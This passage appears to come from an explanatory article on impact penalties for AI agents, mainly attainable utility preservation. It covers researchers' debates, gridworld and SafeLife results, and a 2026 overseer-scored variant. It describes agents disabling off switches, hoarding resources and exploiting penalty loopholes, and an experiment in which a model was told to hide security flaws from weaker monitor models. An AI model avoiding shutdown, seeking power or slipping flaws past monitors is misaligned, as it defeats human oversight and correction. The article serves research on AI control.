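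Shah thought AUP formulas could work around the problem in two ways. One is to use auxiliary goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve, so its ability to achieve them does change as it acts. The other is to compare the agent's plan with something less capable, such as doing nothing for a while. The 2020 revision keeps only the comparison with inaction. Shah thought the revision lost most of the benefit and amounted to telling the agent to pursue its goal, but not in the long term.

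Turner compared his idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity or upgrading machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because it names specific things to avoid. He asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to a steel supplier whose product causes fewer defects. Turner agreed these were good questions but still thought there was a useful distinction to find. He later clarified that he was defending the concept, and that a correct concept was only mild evidence that a formula would work for a superintelligent agent.

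The scaling in the 2020 revision keeps the penalty from vanishing when an offer stays open. Suppose the agent's own goal is ordinary-mode work. Borrowing now instead of one step later gains the agent about 0.8, and doing nothing for a step loses it 0.8. Dividing the gain by the loss and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of about λ.

This solution makes the penalty much less sensitive to size. If the agent could borrow only one extra machine, the gain and the loss from waiting would both be about 0.44, so the penalty would again be about λ. The same thing happens when offers lapse. Borrowing 90 ordinary machines gains the agent 100 and taking 90 efficient ones gains it 300, but the penalty for either is about λ if it is the only offer.

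If both offers are available at once, the penalty for borrowing the ordinary machines is only a third of λ, because the agent would lose 300 by doing nothing. One critic of the revision warned that an agent could exploit this by creating an extremely valuable opportunity and declining it, which would reduce the penalty for a smaller but still dangerous gain in power. Turner replied that bounding the reward might prevent the problem, and that what mattered was whether catastrophic plans were penalized sufficiently more than reasonable ones.

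### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the published version in five small grid worlds. In most of them, an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the researchers subtract 2 from its performance score if it causes a particular side effect. The agent never observes this deduction.

In Options, the agent can trap a crate in a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a person walking back and forth. In Correction, it can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. The other two, Offset and Interference, are the conveyor-belt tests with the vase and the pallet. Each episode lasts at most 20 steps.

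The penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning a random value between 0 and 1 to every state. The weight λ was 0.67. The main agents had a perfect model of their world and planned nine steps ahead, while the "model-free" agent learned from 6,000 practice episodes and compared each action with only one step of inaction.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
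| AUP, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, all changes, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The losses-only agent differed from the full version in only one test, where it disabled the off switch. This supports the argument for penalizing gains, but the evidence covers only one kind of gain.

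Although none of the random goals described the side effects, as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid trapping the crate in Options. Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to increase or decrease together. If that also holds for resources, a designer might not need to list every use for a machine. But random values for states are a poor estimate of how people would value a stockpile, and these worlds were too simple to test whether the method would detect one.

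Turner also tried the gains-only revision on Correction. With the original penalty, a model-free agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1. Almost all of its penalty comes from reaching the goal, which ends the episode and so reduces every auxiliary score to zero. With the revised penalty, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125, so a designer can choose from a wider range of safe weights. The revised penalty applies to the agent's moves on the way to the goal but not to finishing. Each such move can add a penalty of about λ, so a threshold of 0.125 is consistent with about eight penalized moves, though Turner did not give this breakdown.

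### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used a much larger world called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in certain areas or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, which had no effect on its reward.

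Turner and colleagues again penalized all changes in how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary goals, averaged over those goals. SafeLife has billions of states, so they couldn't assign a random value to each one. Instead, they had the agent explore at random, trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on its task with a penalty weight that rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

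They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The results varied by task:

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Creating cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
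| Removing cells | About 75% | Similar |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggested that it might act as reward shaping and help the agent learn faster. They also compared AUP with a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state. The agent with this simpler penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where little changed on its own, but it earned less reward in all three. It usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random.

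One auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight gave worse results, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. As they raised the final penalty weight above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving.

### Did any of these agents have something to hoard?

None of these worlds contained resources like those in the three plans, such as fuel to burn or machines to accumulate. Moving a crate didn't use anything up, and an agent in SafeLife could create or destroy cells any number of times. Disabling the off switch most resembled acquisition, since it gave the agent more time to act. Trapping the crate and destroying green patterns permanently removed options, which made them the closest things to consumption.

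The experiments are therefore good evidence that AUP can reduce irreversible side effects, and some evidence that penalizing gains discourages an agent from avoiding shutdown. They don't show whether AUP would stop an agent from taking 90 machines, or whether it would make the agent keep them afterwards. Turner wrote in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that he had a method for reducing an agent's impact, but not one that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

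Krakovna suggested a more direct test for the 2020 revision. An agent could put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while also taking over the world, or do nothing. The designer would want it to choose the first option. She suspected that the revised penalty would instead make the agent switch between taking over the world and doing nothing as the weight changed, because the penalty and the task reward depend on the same goal and have opposite effects on the agent's choice.

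### What a gains-only penalty misses

Krakovna also objected that the 2020 revision can't prevent side effects, even in principle. Her example was an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escaped and caused a pandemic, the penalty would not apply, because the system wouldn't become any better at designing viruses. The penalty might apply if the system read a biology textbook, since that could make it better at designing them.

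The gains-only rule has the same gap for consumption. FAST burns 150 units of energy without penalty. An agent could also use up a scarce reserve that other people depend on, and the penalty would still be 0 as long as the agent didn't become better at its own task.

Turner agreed that the revision was unsuitable for worlds like SafeLife, where the agent has no other people to take power from. He wanted to prevent power-seeking first, because he thought that designers who couldn't do that had no hope of preventing smaller side effects as well. A very intelligent agent might avoid breaking things because people would notice and object, but only while they still had power over it. Krakovna was less sure that power-seeking would be the main danger. She pointed out that pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world.

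A gains-only penalty may also fail to penalize stockpiles that don't help with the agent's own goal. Suppose the agent's only goal is to finish one job, which it can already do, and the timing doesn't matter. Its attainable utility is 50 with or without 90 extra machines, so the penalty for taking them is zero. By Turner's reasoning this is harmless, because the agent has no motive to take them. But it also has no motive to refuse or return them, and somebody else could take control of the agent and use them.

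### From auxiliary goals to overseers

AUP requires the designer to estimate how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which is difficult for a language model working on open-ended tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, replaces these estimates with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models or any other method of rating an action:

penalty = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(baseline action)|

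Here qᵢ is overseer i's score, and the baseline is a cautious default such as doing nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λ × penalty, where U is its own score for the action. After each action, the method adjusts the weight:

next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one violation raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. The long-run violation rate then converges to at most α, provided the baseline action is always safe and the penalty for every other action is above zero.

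In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems, each with a different step limit. Half the time, the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the solution with the most steps. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each solution, and the solution with the fewest steps was the baseline. With a target of 5%, the method chose a flawed solution 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% when always choosing the solution with the most steps. But its chosen solutions fixed only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% for the solutions with the most steps.

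The penalty didn't measure resources, although the three settings were called "resource levels". The agent's own score rose with the number of steps it used, and the overseers looked only for suspicious code. A long solution received a large penalty only if the overseers scored it very differently from the short one.

The paper also compares the method with ordinary AUP in a grid world where an agent crosses cells inhabited by eight species, whose numbers rise and fall with the seasons. The auxiliary goals were to avoid harming each species. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the AUP agent harmed something on 22.5% of its steps and earned a total reward of 62. The adjustable version did so on 22.9% of its steps and earned 70. In a winter test, when there were few animals, the AUP agent once stood still for 33 steps, while the adjustable version never waited more than 12. The adjustable version harmed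 55 animals in that test, compared with 19 for the AUP agent, because it moved around more.

A designer could use this method for resources by having one overseer score how much each action takes and another score how much it uses up. But because the penalty uses the absolute value of the difference from the baseline action, if the baseline takes 10 machines, an agent that manages with 5 gets the same penalty as one that takes 15. To avoid this, the designer would need a baseline that takes as little as possible, or would have to count only differences in the harmful direction.
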